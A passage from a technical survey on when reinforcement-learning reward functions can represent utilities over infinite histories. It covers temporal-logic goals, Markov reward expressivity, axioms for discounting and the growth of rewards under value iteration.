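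For a goal that the agent either achieves or fails, this rule can be stated in terms of an observer who watches the history unfold and guesses after every step whether the agent will achieve the goal. An exact reward function exists if and only if some rule for guessing changes its answer only finitely often on every history and ends with the right one. (If the observer has estimates that approach 0 or 1, they can guess yes whenever the estimate is above 1/2.) For "never choose b", the observer guesses yes until the first b. For "choose b exactly once", the observer starts with no, switches to yes at the first b and back to no at the second, so the reward is γ^(−(t−1)) for the first b and −γ^(−(t−1)) for the second, where t is the step at which that b occurs. For "choose b infinitely often", no rule works, because the construction above can make any observer switch forever.

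Elekes, Flesch and colleagues (2020), in *Games characterizing limsup functions and Baire class 1 functions*, turn the same idea into a game that covers every real-valued function of a history. The first player builds the history symbol by symbol. After each symbol, the second player names two numbers, and wins if the limit superior of the first numbers and the limit inferior of the second both equal the value of the finished history. The second player has a winning strategy exactly when the function is of Baire class 1, and otherwise the first player has one. So for every utility that no reward function represents, a single strategy for choosing the next symbol based on the reward sums so far defeats every reward function.

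The proof that the first player can win generalises the alternation between b's and a's. It requires a closed set of histories (one that contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members) on which the function jumps by at least some fixed amount near every member. The first player steers towards a history with nearly the highest value until the second player's number comes close to that value, then towards one with nearly the lowest value, and so on. For "infinitely often", the set of all histories works, since every prefix has continuations with utility 1 and others with utility 0. For "never choose b", the jump occurs only at aaaa…. Once a history contains a b, its utility is fixed, so the first player cannot keep switching.

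Elekes and colleagues also study functions that equal the limit superior of some estimate on prefixes, whether or not the estimate converges. "Infinitely often b" is one such function, since U is exactly the limit superior of an estimate that is 1 if the latest action was b and 0 otherwise. Such payoffs are common in gambling theory and game theory, where they represent a preference for receiving a high payoff again and again. An agent could maximise such a payoff directly, but it would no longer be maximising a sum of rewards.

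### When no policy is optimal

An optimal policy may not exist even when a reward function represents the utility. In the example that Wyeth and Hutter share with Mennen, no policy is optimal, because choosing b for the first time at step t has utility 1 − 1/t and never choosing b has utility 0. This utility function is of Baire class 1, and a reward of (1 − 1/t)γ^(−(t−1)) for the first b represents it exactly.

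A bounded discounted reward cannot do this, because its return is continuous and every continuous utility has an optimal policy in every environment. To see why, take deterministic policies π_1, π_2, … whose expected utilities approach the supremum. There are finitely many actions, so infinitely many of these policies choose the same first action. Infinitely many of those also respond the same way to every possible first observation, and so on for each later step. Let π* be the policy that makes these shared choices. For every n, it agrees with infinitely many of the π_k through step n.

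The expected value of the highest utility still possible after n steps depends only on what the policy does in those steps, so it is the same for π* and every policy that agrees with π* through step n. It is at least as high as the expected utility of each of those policies, and therefore at least as high as the supremum. If U is continuous, the highest utility still possible approaches the actual utility along every history as n grows. The expected utility of π* is then at least the supremum, so π* is optimal.

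In Mennen's example, π_k is the policy that first chooses b at step k. As k grows, these policies choose a for more steps, so π* always chooses a. Along aaaa…, the highest utility still possible stays at 1, but the actual utility is 0, so the argument fails at its last step. Therefore, no bounded discounted reward represents this utility in any of the three senses. A designer who can accept a loss of 1% can give a reward of 1 for each a during the first 99 steps and 1 for each b afterwards. The agent then chooses b at step 100 and gets utility 0.99.

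The proof uses only half of continuity. It requires the highest utility still possible to approach U, but it doesn't require this of the lowest. "Never choose b" meets this requirement, so it has an optimal policy in every environment even though its spread never shrinks. The other two goals do not meet it, and versions of them about observations can lack an optimal policy. For example, suppose that the first b, if chosen at step t, makes a light flash forever with probability 1 − 1/t, and that later b's do nothing. An agent that wants to see at least one flash, or infinitely many, can always do better by choosing b later. Wyeth and Hutter mention this danger for tail events, whose occurrence does not depend on any finite number of steps, as a reason to consider only preferences about events at finite times. That restriction is stronger than necessary to ensure that an optimal policy exists.

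### Goals written in temporal logic

These goals arise in reinforcement learning when researchers specify tasks in linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL formulas describe infinite sequences with operators such as "next", "until", "always" and "eventually". "Always not b" is a safety goal, "eventually b" is a reachability goal, and "always eventually b" means that b holds infinitely often. The utility of a history is 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, so a policy's expected utility is the probability that its history satisfies the formula. Formulas are easier to check than hand-written rewards, but most learning algorithms need rewards, so researchers try to translate the formulas into rewards.

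They usually assume an environment with finitely many known states but unknown transition probabilities. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, call a translation optimality-preserving if every policy that is optimal for the reward is also optimal for the goal, whatever the probabilities are. This is the weakest of the three senses, which requires only a shared optimal policy, except that here one reward must work for a whole family of environments. The designer can't simply reward the optimal actions, because those depend on the unknown probabilities.

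Alur and colleagues prove that for any bounded discounted reward, there is an environment where maximising the expected return does not maximise the probability of reaching the goal. This holds however close the discount factor is to 1, and even if the reward depends on the whole history so far. They prove the same for safety. In their counterexample for reachability, the agent chooses between two routes. The quick route either reaches the goal at once or fails forever, while the slow route leads to a waiting state from which the agent reaches the goal with probability q at each step. If the quick route always succeeds and q is zero, the quick route must have a higher expected return by some margin. Because steps in the distant future add almost nothing to the return, the quick route still has a higher expected return when q is tiny and the quick route fails very rarely. But for any positive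 q, the slow route eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, so it is better than a quick route that sometimes fails.

For example, let the quick route succeed with probability 0.9, and pay 1 on arrival at the goal. The return of the quick route is 0.9 for every γ. The slow route has the following returns:

| q | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 | Slow route wins if γ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
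| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.9989 |
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99989 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.999989 |

For each q, some γ is close enough to 1, but no single γ is close enough for every q. In a known environment, this method can therefore give the reward and the utility function the same optimal policy, but their expected values match only in the limit as γ approaches 1. A reward of γ^(−(t−1)) on arrival would avoid the problem, since its return is exactly 1 on every history that reaches the goal. This reward grows without limit, so the theorem doesn't exclude it.

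**Discounting only when a reward is given**

For the goal "infinitely often b", giving every b the same reward can rank routes incorrectly even when γ is close to 1. Suppose one route has a 0.9 probability of producing a b at every step and a 0.1 probability of never producing one, while another is certain to produce a b every 100 steps. The second route has the higher utility, 1 against 0.9, but as γ approaches 1 its expected discounted reward is only about a ninetieth of the first's. This happens because the reward depends on how frequently b occurs, while the utility depends only on whether b occurs infinitely often.

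One remedy is to pay 1 − γ₁ for each b and to apply the discount γ₁ only at those steps, so that waiting costs nothing. A history with N b's then has the return

(1−γ₁)(1 + γ₁ + … + γ₁^(N−1)) = 1 − γ₁^N,

and a history with infinitely many b's has the return 1, however rare they are. Alur and colleagues describe an equivalent scheme without discounting, in which each b ends the interaction with probability 1 − λ and the agent tries to make it end. After N b's, the probability that it has ended is 1 − λ^N.

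Under the return 1 − γ₁^N, a large finite number of b's is worth almost as much as infinitely many. For example, suppose one route produces a b at every step, but each b has a 0.1% chance of being the last. The b's are certain to stop eventually, so the route's utility is 0. At γ₁ = 0.99 its expected return is 0.91, more than the 0.9 of a route that produces b's forever with probability 0.9. At γ₁ = 0.999 its expected return drops to 0.50, and the agent correctly chooses the second route. So this method also gives a shared optimal policy only when γ₁ is above a threshold that depends on the unknown probabilities. According to Alur and colleagues, practitioners simply pick a large default value.

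Bozkurt and colleagues (2020) also apply a second factor γ₂ < 1 at the steps without a reward. Yang and colleagues show that this makes the return a computable, and therefore continuous, function of the history. However, it also brings back some of the penalty for waiting. With γ₁ = 0.99 and γ₂ = 0.9999, one b every 100 steps is worth about 0.51, less than the 0.9 of the risky route. With γ₂ = 0.999999, it is worth 0.99. Yang and colleagues call such methods "LTL-in-the-limit" because the optimal policy for the reward becomes optimal for the formula only in a limit that the parameters never reach, so with fixed parameters the agent learns a substitute for the goal.

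**Average reward.** The third method replaces the discounted sum with the long-run average reward per step. For reachability, the agent receives 0 at each step until it first reaches the goal and 1 at each step from then on. For safety, it receives 1 at each step until the first violation and 0 from then on. Alur and colleagues prove that the expected average then equals the probability of success for every policy in every environment, which is the strictest sense of representation.

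Averaging rewards works for every utility that has a reward function at all. The reward at each step is the running estimate V(h_t) itself, rather than the change in it. If V(h_t) approaches U(h), so does its average, and the estimates can stay within the range of U. Utilities that force discounted rewards to grow without limit can therefore have bounded rewards under averaging. Averaging still cannot represent "infinitely often b" in this strict sense, because the average over the first n steps is itself an estimate that depends only on the prefix, so the alternating history is a counterexample here too.

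A shared optimal policy is still possible for that goal, but the reward has to take the environment into account. Alur and colleagues show that no finite-memory reward rule works in all environments if it depends only on whether b occurs. A rule could give reward for 100 steps after each b, but then a route with a b every 10,000 steps would earn almost as little as one without any. They left open whether a rule designed for the particular states and actions could succeed.

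*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows that long-run average rewards can represent LTL goals and the larger class of ω-regular goals, which are those a finite automaton can recognise. The reward needs some memory of past steps. In the paper's example, a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. The car spends nearly all its time elsewhere whether or not it has made the visit, so a reward based only on the latest step gives both behaviours the same average. A reward rule that counts visits can give 1 at every step after the first visit and stop at the second.

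The general construction tracks the state of the environment together with the state of the automaton, and finds regions where the agent can stay forever while satisfying the goal. Within these, it selects smaller regions with one prescribed action in each state, and gives an average reward of 1 only to an agent that eventually commits to those actions. Rewarding every step in the larger regions would fail because, if the goal is "infinitely often b", an agent could enter a region where action b is available and then choose action a forever. Prescribing actions resembles the trick of rewarding the optimal action, but the prescribed actions only keep the agent in a good region, and the agent must work out how to get there. The first version of the construction requires the designer to know which transitions are possible, and a later version removes this requirement. For all transition probabilities,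 the reward and the goal share an optimal policy, but their rankings of policies can differ, since an agent that satisfies the goal in some other way can get an average below 1.

A correct translation does not make these goals easy to learn. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula is learnable to a chosen accuracy and confidence, with a number of samples fixed in advance, if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to settle whether it is true. These are exactly the formulas with a continuous utility. The spread of a yes-or-no utility is always 0 or 1, so it can shrink to zero only by reaching zero, and with finite alphabets it must do so on every history within the same fixed number of steps. So the LTL goals that are learnable in this sense are exactly those with bounded discounted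 rewards.

Alur and colleagues prove the negative half for safety with an example similar to this one. An agent can stay in one room or move permanently to another. One room is safe, and in the other each step has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. After 1,000 steps in each room, the agent has most likely seen no disaster in either, yet an agent that stays forever is certain to avoid disaster in the safe room and certain to meet it in the other. Discounted returns, by contrast, change only slightly when the transition probabilities change slightly. The researchers also show that, for this reason, no translation of safety into discounted rewards that simulates at most one step of the original environment at a time can guarantee that policies nearly optimal for the rewards are nearly optimal for safety.

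An agent can still learn an optimal policy if the number of samples is unlimited. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* gives an algorithm that solves a series of discounted problems with increasing accuracy, using discount factors that approach 1. It proves that the algorithm's policies eventually become optimal for the average reward, and hence for the formula. The agent doesn't need to know the threshold for γ, because the discount factors eventually pass it, but no number of samples chosen in advance guarantees that they have done so.

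## Rewards that depend only on the latest step

So far a reward could depend on the whole prefix, but most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest state and action. Abel and colleagues focus on Markov rewards because they are standard in the field and match the ordinary idea of the immediate worth of a situation. Rewards that depend on the whole prefix are also hard to learn, since the number of possible prefixes grows quickly with their length.

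With finitely many states and actions, a Markov reward takes only finitely many values, so it is always bounded. However, many bounded utility functions can't be represented by a Markov reward.

### How much memory a reward needs

Take the environment with a single observation, and let U be 1 if the first two actions match and 0 otherwise. A Markov reward here consists of two numbers, r(a) and r(b). Suppose the agent chooses b at every step from the third onwards, and let K be the discounted value of those later rewards. The four possible returns are

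- aa: r(a) + γr(a) + K
- bb: r(b) + γr(b) + K
- ab: r(a) + γr(b) + K
- ba: r(b) + γr(a) + K

The first two returns add up to the same total as the last two, but the utilities add up to 2 for the first pair and 0 for the second. Changing γ or rescaling U doesn't remove the contradiction. A reward that also depends on the step number fails too, because the value of the second action must depend on the first. A Markov reward can still have an optimal policy that is also optimal for U. For example, a reward of 1 for every a makes aaaa… optimal.

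Adding the first action to the state makes U representable again. The agent's memory needs four values: nothing chosen yet, first action a, first action b, and finished. A reward of 1/γ for a match at step 2, and 0 otherwise, gives a return of exactly U.

There is a general test for whether a finite memory is enough. Fix a reference continuation g₀, and for each prefix h_n and each continuation g let

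F(g) = γ^(−n) [U(h_n followed by g) − U(h_n followed by g₀)].

This function measures how much the choice of continuation matters after h_n, in the units of the agent's next reward. *A bounded utility has a reward with finite memory and discount factor γ if and only if the prefixes produce only finitely many different functions F.*

One direction is immediate, since two prefixes that leave the memory in the same state are followed by the same rewards. For the other direction, use F itself as the memory, and let the reward for the next step x be F(x followed by g₀). Then

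F(x followed by g) = F(x followed by g₀) + γF′(g),

where F′ is the function after the step x. So F and x determine both the reward and the next memory state. Repeating the step produces the discounted sum of rewards plus γ^n times the latest F. With only finitely many bounded functions, that last term vanishes as n grows, and the return equals U up to a constant.

In the β example, F after n steps is (β/γ)^n times the F at the start. Unless γ = β, these functions are all different, so the agent has to count its steps to know what an a is worth. It also has to count them for "never choose b". One bit of memory is enough to recognise the first b, but dividing by γ^(t−1) makes the penalty for it depend on the step number.

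Some utilities fail the test at every γ. The square of the halving utility has bounded rewards at γ = 1/2, because its spread is at most 2 × 2^(−n). But after n a's, a continuation with halving utility v is worth

(1 − 2^(−n) + 2^(−n)v)².

The v² term shrinks relative to the v term at every step, so the shape of F keeps changing, and no finite memory is enough.

### Acceptable policies that no Markov reward picks out

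Abel and colleagues ask what a designer can express with a Markov reward in one known environment. The environment has finitely many states and includes the discount factor, and policies are deterministic and depend only on the current state. The designer names a set of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses this set if every acceptable policy has the optimal expected return from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one.

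Their main example of a set that no Markov reward expresses has two states and two actions. It consists of the policies that take a different action in each state. Suppose that the environment alternates between the states s₀ and s₁ whatever the agent does. A policy that takes action x in s₀ and action y in s₁ has the value

V(x, y) = [r(s₀, x) + γ r(s₁, y)] / (1 − γ²).

Therefore V(1, 2) + V(2, 1) = V(1, 1) + V(2, 2), so the two acceptable policies cannot both have higher values than the two unacceptable ones. This is the matching example with the preference reversed. According to Abel and colleagues, changing the transition probabilities or discount factor does not remove the problem.

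They also consider a looser standard, under which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. Suppose that only the policy (2, 2) is unacceptable. A reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 gives the other three policies higher values than (2, 2). But if those three must have the same value, the formula for V implies that (2, 2) has that value too.

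*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* gives the exact condition when policies may also randomise. A set of policies is the set of optimal policies for some Markov reward if and only if each state has a list of permitted actions and the set contains exactly the policies that always choose from these lists. The set of policies that "always go in the same direction" doesn't meet this condition, because the lists would have to permit every direction in every state, and an agent could then go in different directions in different states. Requiring an agent to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability doesn't meet it either, since any reward that makes this optimal also makes it optimal to play rock every time.

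A designer can check efficiently whether a given task has a Markov reward. A policy's expected return is the sum of r(s, a) over all states and actions, weighted by the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. These weights don't depend on the reward, so requiring one policy to have a higher return than another gives a linear inequality in the unknown values r(s, a). Linear programming then finds a reward that satisfies all the inequalities or shows that none exists. The method also works for several environments at once, but a task may have a Markov reward in each environment without having a single one that works in all of them.

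To see how common failure is, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward. The proportion that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because random sets are a poor model of what designers want, the experiment shows only that failures also occur outside contrived cases.

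*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies can be characterised by a multidimensional Markov reward. In the alternating environment, let the first reward be 1 for action 1 in s₀, 1/γ for action 1 in s₁, and 0 otherwise, and let the second reward be the negative of the first. After both returns are multiplied by 1 − γ², the first equals the number of states in which the policy takes action 1. Requiring the first to be at least 1 and the second to be at least −1 therefore selects exactly the policies that take different actions in the two states. This method imposes two constraints instead of maximising one number.

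### Preferences that ignore the past

Decision theorists start from preferences and ask which ones have a Markov reward. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) starts with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for lotteries over finite sequences of transitions, where a transition consists of a state, an action and the next state. It adds one axiom, memorylessness: if two lotteries over futures start from the same state, putting the same past in front of both does not change which is better.

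The matching utility violates this axiom, because the better second action depends on the first. When the axiom holds, take a transition x and compare the utility u(τ) of each future τ with the utility u(x·τ) of x followed by τ. Both rank all lotteries over futures in the same way. By the uniqueness of expected utility, one must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant:

u(x·τ) = r(x) + m(x) u(τ), with m(x) > 0.

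With the utility of the empty sequence set to 0, memoryless preferences need two numbers for each transition, a reward r(x) and a multiplier m(x) on everything that follows. Ordinary discounting is the case where m(x) is the same γ for every transition.

A stronger axiom, additivity, removes the multiplier. Suppose that one lottery gives L after the past τ₁ with probability p and N otherwise, while another gives M after τ₁ with probability p and K otherwise. Replacing τ₁ by any other past τ₂ in both must leave the preference unchanged. To see what this does, start from the trivial indifference between "τ or nothing" and "nothing or τ", each at even odds. By additivity, the agent stays indifferent if x comes before the first item on each side, so "x·τ or nothing" is as good as "x or τ". In utilities,

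r(x) + m(x)u(τ) = r(x) + u(τ),

and m(x) = 1 whenever some future has a utility other than 0. The result is a plain, undiscounted sum. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh recover a discount factor by letting the interaction end with an extra probability of 1 − γ at each step.

Under their strongest axiom, only the first and last states matter, as in chess but not gymnastics. Utility is then φ(s′) − φ(s) for some potential φ on states. Armstrong's telescoping sum reduces to this form when the running estimate depends only on the current state.

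### Temporal γ-indifference

Bowling and colleagues state their additional axiom as an exact indifference. In their framework a transition x is a pair of an observation and an action, and each has a discount γ(x) between 0 and 1. For all distributions A and B over finite histories and every transition x, the agent must be indifferent between

1/(1+γ(x)) (x·A) + γ(x)/(1+γ(x)) B

and

1/(1+γ(x)) (x·B) + γ(x)/(1+γ(x)) A.

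In terms of utility, x·A beats x·B by γ(x) times as much as A beats B. If γ(x) = 1, the agent faces two histories with equal probability and doesn't care which of them x delays. Setting B to the empty history gives

u(x·h) = r(x) + γ(x)u(h).

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences have a representation of this form exactly when they satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and temporal γ-indifference.

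They also state that the axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(x) may be any non-negative number. But their proof assumes that γ(x) is positive, and this assumption is necessary because if γ(x) = 0, the agent is indifferent between all futures after x, whereas memorylessness would preserve every strict preference between them.

Discounts of 0 and 1 are useful on endless histories. For "never choose b", a gets reward 0 and discount 1, and b gets reward −1 and discount 0. The return is then 0 for aaaa… and −1 for every other history, without memory or growing penalties. For "choose b at some time", the reward for b is 1 instead. Both goals required growing rewards under every discount schedule considered earlier, because those schedules fixed the weight of each step in advance. Here the weights depend on the agent's choices and need not shrink while it keeps choosing a. "Choose b infinitely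 often" remains impossible to represent, because the sum so far still depends only on the prefix.

### Comparing finite horizons instead of infinite sums

Bowling and colleagues state their axioms for finite histories, so they need a further rule to compare policies that run forever. They count one policy as at least as good as another if, for some N and every n ≥ N, its distribution over n-step histories is at least as good as the other's. They compare expected sums of rewards over the first n steps in the same way.

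This rule can rank policies whose infinite sums of rewards don't converge. Without a discount, earning 2 at every step ranks above earning 1, although both totals are infinite. More generally, the researchers show that a policy with a higher average reward eventually has a higher running total and keeps it, so the rule covers average-reward problems as well as discounted and episodic ones.

But this criterion cannot rank some pairs of histories. Suppose a earns 1, b earns −1, and rewards are undiscounted. Repeating abba forever produces running totals that cycle through 1, 0, −1, 0, while repeating baab produces totals that cycle through −1, 0, 1, 0. Neither total stays level with or ahead of the other, so neither history is at least as good as the other, even though the completeness axiom holds at every finite horizon.

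The rule can also rank one policy above another when a utility over infinite histories treats them as equal. Under the halving utility, abbb… and baaa… are both worth 1/2. But after n steps, abbb… has collected 1/2 and baaa… only 1/2 − 1/2^n, so the rule counts abbb… as strictly better. A lottery between baaa… and aaaa… eventually overtakes abbb… if it gives aaaa… any positive probability. No probability makes the agent exactly indifferent, so the continuity axiom for lotteries fails for endless policies. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues is therefore not about representing a utility U over infinite histories, although the rule and U agree whenever the sums converge to different values.

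### Discounts that depend on state and action

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier derived a variable discount from seven axioms. His preferences are over prospects, each of which is a starting state together with a policy. He avoids comparing completed histories because they leave open what the agent would have done in situations that it risked but did not meet. Four of the axioms are those of expected utility. The others are:

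- Irrelevance of unrealisable actions: two policies that produce the same process from a state are equally good there.
- Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks plans for the time after an action in the same way before and after it takes the action, as long as it does not yet know the next state.
- Horizon continuity: the utility of following policy Π for n steps and then switching to Ω approaches the utility of Π as n grows.

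Horizon continuity has the same role as Armstrong's condition that a sufficiently late switch to the baseline hardly matters. Pitis also assumes that preferences over prospects do not depend on the time or on earlier events. It follows that

U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)],

where s′ is the next state and Γ(s, a) is positive but may exceed 1.

**The cliff example**

Pitis illustrates the need for Γ with an agent that walks forever beside a cliff. It can step down from the high path to the middle one and from there to the low one, but cannot climb back. Staying on the high path forever has utility 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. Pitis also assigns utilities to four routes that change paths. A Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model with a Markov reward and a constant γ, cannot produce all these utilities if it has one state for each path.

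For any γ below 1, though, there is exactly one MDP that gives the optimal policy its true utility in every state, and does the same for each single action followed by the optimal policy. Its reward is

R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γE[U*(s′)],

where U* is the utility of acting optimally from then on. In the cliff example at γ = 0.9, this MDP values staying on the high path at −30 and staying on the middle path at −20, so it reverses their order.

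This happens because the formula uses only single departures from the optimal policy. Suppose stepping down from the middle path at once is worth 80, and waiting one step first is worth 70. The reward for waiting is then 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, so waiting forever is worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20, whatever utility the designer assigned to it. With a separate discount for waiting, a reward of 0 and Γ = 0.875 give the correct utilities, 70 for waiting one step and 0 for waiting forever.

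For finitely many states, Pitis also derives a formula for the error, meaning the gap between a policy's true utility and its value in this MDP. The error is a linear function of how far the policy's value falls below the optimal value in the MDP. A nearly optimal policy therefore has a small error, but the ranking of worse policies can still be wrong.

**Discounts above 1**

Future rewards can lose weight over time even when one state's discount factor is above 1. Suppose an environment alternates between two states whose factors are 2 and 1/4. The weight on future rewards then halves every two steps. For an agent that starts in the first state, rescaling the rewards in the second state turns this into a constant discount factor of √(1/2), about 0.71.

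Pitis attributes the usual upper limit of 1 on Γ(s, a) to Meyer (1976) and Epstein (1983), who assume that utility is bounded over arbitrary sequences of outcomes. Putting the same pair (s, a) k times in front of two sequences with different utilities multiplies the gap between their utilities by Γ(s, a)^k. If Γ(s, a) were above 1, the gap would grow without limit as k increases, which contradicts boundedness.

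Pitis objects that the repeated sequence may be impossible, just as a chess game cannot consist of the move e4 repeated. In the alternating environment, the factor 2 never occurs twice in a row, so utilities stay bounded. His objection applies when the designer requires bounded utility only for sequences that can occur, but not when utility is bounded over all sequences of actions and observations, because those include repetitions of every pair.

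Discount factors near 1 are also hard to set by hand. Pitis notes that raising the factor from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of receiving a constant reward forever by more than 10%.

### The economists' version

Pitis credits the first axioms for discounted utility over time to the economist Tjalling Koopmans (1960). Koopmans considered streams of outcomes, one for each period. His stationarity axiom requires that if two streams start with the same outcome, removing it and moving everything else one period earlier leaves their order unchanged. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note the resemblance to memorylessness. Stationarity alone would still allow the first outcome to change the weight of the rest. Koopmans also required independence between periods, so that trade-offs among some periods do not depend on what happens in the others. Utility then has the additive form

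u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + u₃(x₃) + …

Stationarity requires u₂, u₃, … to rank streams the same way as u₁, u₂, …. Additive utilities of this kind are unique up to scale and added constants, so each u_(t+1) is the same multiple γ of u_t, apart from a constant. This gives constant discounting, Σ γ^(t−1) u(x_t). Under this form, outcomes in different periods cannot complement each other. For example, the pleasure of a meal cannot depend on what the agent ate the day before.

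Koopmans's axioms unintentionally require the utility u of a single period to be bounded, because every possible stream must have a finite utility. If u were unbounded, one could choose an outcome x_t for each period with u(x_t) ≥ γ^(−(t−1)). Every discounted term would then be at least 1, so the sum would be infinite. The difficulty comes from the most extreme streams, since any stream that is constant from some period onwards has a finite discounted sum even if u is unbounded. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker removed the restriction in 2008. With finitely many actions and observations, u is bounded anyway, so the restriction matters only when a single period has infinitely many possible outcomes, such as sums of money.

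### Continuous payoffs that need no memory

The theorems so far derive a discount from axioms about preferences. Kozachinskiy instead asks for which continuous payoffs optimal play never requires memory. In his deterministic games, two players with opposed interests produce the string of labels by moving along the edges of a finite graph. A strategy is positional if it always takes the same edge from the same node. Kozachinskiy proves that both players have optimal positional strategies in every such game exactly when the payoff φ is prefix-monotone. This means that there are no prefixes x and y and continuations α and β with

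φ(xα) > φ(xβ) and φ(yα) < φ(yβ).

Under this condition, the past can make the agent indifferent between two futures but cannot reverse their order. The condition is a version of memorylessness for histories instead of lotteries. Multi-discounted payoffs, in which each label has its own reward and discount, satisfy it, but they are not the only payoffs that do. Any increasing function of a multi-discounted payoff also satisfies it.

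Kozachinskiy proves that this extra freedom disappears in Markov decision processes, where every continuous payoff for which positional policies are always enough is multi-discounted. The converse is a classical result: multi-discounted payoffs need only positional strategies, even in two-player games with chance. Kozachinskiy's result disproves Hugo Gimbert's conjecture that any payoff with positional optimal play in deterministic one-player games also has it in Markov decision processes.

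The squared halving utility shows what goes wrong. Let chance decide whether the first label is a or b, and then bring the agent to the same node in either case. There it chooses between a safe future, abba repeated forever, and a fair coin toss between aaaa… and bbbb…. Under the unsquared utility the safe future is worth 0.6 and the two outcomes of the toss 1 and 0. The expected squared utilities are:

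| First label | Safe future | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.64 | 0.625 |
| b | 0.09 | 0.125 |

The agent should play safe after a and gamble after b, so it must remember the first label. If the outcomes were certain, squaring would not change any choice.

### Objections to the axioms

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people often violate the axioms of expected utility. Bowling and colleagues reply that people may pursue a goal irrationally even if the goal itself satisfies the axioms. But this distinction between goals and behaviour is not evidence that human goals do satisfy the axioms.

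Goals with several parts raise a harder problem because they can violate the independence axiom. A taxi company might want the highest expected income subject to an expected safety margin of at least zero. Suppose option A has income 1 and margin 0, option B has income 2 and margin −1, and option C has income 0 and margin 1. A is better than B, because B breaks the constraint. But an even-odds mixture of A and C has expected income 0.5, while the same mixture of B and C has expected income 1 and expected margin 0, so the mixture with B is better.

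Bowling and colleagues argue that such goals also violate a requirement that is harder to give up. The ranking of continuations should not change once the history before them is certain, but the taxi company would plan to take B if the toss did not produce C, and then prefer A once the toss had gone that way. A company with a thousand taxis could answer that half of them do get C, so it cares about the average over both cases. But then the constraint on averages is a preference about the whole fleet, which no utility function on one taxi's history can express.

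Aversion to risk is a similar case. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1, and wants to maximise the mean total minus three times its variance. Its best policy is to choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure of Markov rewards here to temporal γ-indifference, and propose adding the first reward to the state. A reward for choosing the opposite then produces the right behaviour, but it does not reproduce the agent's preferences. The agent prefers a certain total of 1 to a certain total of 0. If each is mixed at even odds with a total of 0, however, it prefers the second mixture, which scores 0, to the first, which scores 0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.25. This violates independence, and adding more memory to the state cannot change that. A risk-averse utility function of the total, by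 contrast, satisfies independence and needs only a memory of the running total.

Rationality does not require memorylessness, since having made a promise gives someone reason to act differently. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest putting the relevant part of the past into the state. Pitis shows how to do this in general, by merging two histories into one state if they end in the same place and lead to the same preferences over policies. Under this construction, the axiom constrains the description of the state, not the goal. However, there can be uncountably many merged states even if the original environment has finitely many states.

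## Learning and planning when rewards grow

A Markov reward on finitely many states is bounded, and the standard guarantees for planning and learning algorithms assume bounded rewards. Utilities that fade more slowly than γ^n violate this assumption. For some of these utilities, the assumption fails only because of the choice of γ, and measuring values on a different scale restores the guarantees. For others, no scale restores them, but an agent may still be able to learn the goal.

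### What bounded rewards guarantee

Let J(h_n) be the highest expected discounted sum of rewards still to come after the prefix h_n, counting the next reward at face value. If no reward is larger than B in size, J is at most B/(1−γ) in size. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

J(h_n) = max over actions of E[r(h_(n+1)) + γ J(h_(n+1))].

Value iteration solves this equation by starting from any guess for J, putting it into the right-hand side to get a new guess, and repeating. If two guesses differ by at most e at every prefix, they differ by at most γe after an update, because the rewards are the same in both and the guesses are multiplied by γ. Such an update is called a contraction. If the first guess is 0 everywhere, the error after k updates is at most γ^k B/(1−γ).

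Majeed and Hutter, who treat whole histories as states, keep rewards between 0 and 1, so J lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, the error is at most 100 at the start and below 0.01 after 917 updates. Making k updates from a guess of 0 is equivalent to planning k steps ahead, so planning 917 steps ahead is enough for that accuracy. An agent that always takes an action with the highest value on the right-hand side is optimal.

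Bounds on the number of samples also depend on the largest reward. The simulation lemma of Kearns and Singh (1998) limits the harm from planning with estimated probabilities. Tessler and Mannor (2020), in *Reward Tweaking*, give a version for interactions of T steps. If the estimated probabilities of the next state are off by at most ε_P in total, and R is the largest reward, the value of any policy is off by at most

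γ(1−γ^T) R ε_P / (2(1−γ)²).

For γ = 0.99, T = 1,000 and R = 1, the bound is about 4,950 ε_P. If the rewards instead grow by a factor of 1/γ at every step, R is about 23,000 and the bound exceeds 100 million ε_P. This is far too pessimistic, because only the last reward is that large and discounting reduces it to 1. We can lower the bound to about 250,000 ε_P with the same argument by using the actual range of the remaining rewards at each step.

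### What fails when rewards grow

Take the β example with β = 0.9 and γ = 0.8, where an a at step t earns 0.9 × (0.9/0.8)^(t−1). After n steps, the best remaining return is

J(h_n) = 9 × (0.9/0.8)^n,

which is 9 at the start and about 1.2 million after 100 steps. A first guess of 0 is therefore infinitely far from J if distance means the largest error at any prefix. The update still multiplies finite distances by γ, but this says nothing about an infinite one.

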